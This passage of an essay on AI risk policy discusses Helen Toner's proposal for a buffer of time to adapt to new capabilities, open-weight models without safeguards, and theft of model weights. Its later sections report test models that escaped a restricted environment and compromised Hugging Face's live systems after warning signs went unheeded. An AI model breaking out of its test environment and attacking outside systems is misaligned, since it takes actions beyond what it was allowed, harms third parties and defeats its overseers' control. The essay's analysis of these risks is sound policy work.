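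Half a year is enough time to patch known weaknesses in important systems, but too short for many of the measures Toner has in mind. Researchers have tried for decades to develop one of Toner's examples, a universal flu vaccine, without success.

The buffer can also be shorter than the lag. The selected organisations got Mythos Preview only two months before the public got a model of the same class. From then on, anyone who could get past the public model's safeguards had access to similar abilities. In October, Epoch AI found that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each.

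Other considerations suggest a longer buffer. Developers may forecast an ability before they release a model that has it, which gives defenders more time to prepare. AISI's simulated networks also had no active defenders, so a real attack might require more skill than its tests did.

Toner's proposal offers little support for wide release as a source of warning. The warning has to come from forecasts, tests or a small group of early users, because wide release of a model without effective safeguards ends the buffer of time for adapting. The proposal covers only misuse by people, not AI systems that escape human control, and Toner does not claim that adaptation will be enough if AI advances very fast or several threats arrive together.

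### Catastrophes that do not need many users

An attacker needs only one copy of a capable model. If someone used it to make a dangerous pathogen, the number of deaths would not depend on how many other people used the same model for homework or programming. Access matters more than adoption here, because an unpopular open-weight model is still available to anyone who looks for it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks involving cyberattacks or potentially dangerous biology.

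Thieves could also take an unreleased model. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. They warn that a thief could remove the safeguards from a model more capable than any available for download.

A model can also cause harm during testing. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports OpenAI's announcement in July 2026 that models it was testing had escaped a restricted test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems. They carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. The harm depended on what the models could reach from inside OpenAI, not on how many customers they had.

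Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, according to the company's own technical report (described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

Such failures could become more important if AI progress speeds up. Christiano expected that with fast enough progress, the problems in *What failure looks like* would occur inside an AI company rather than across the world. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies already have more capable models than those they offer the public. The public cannot report flaws in a model it has never used, so any warning would have to come from the company's own staff and monitors.
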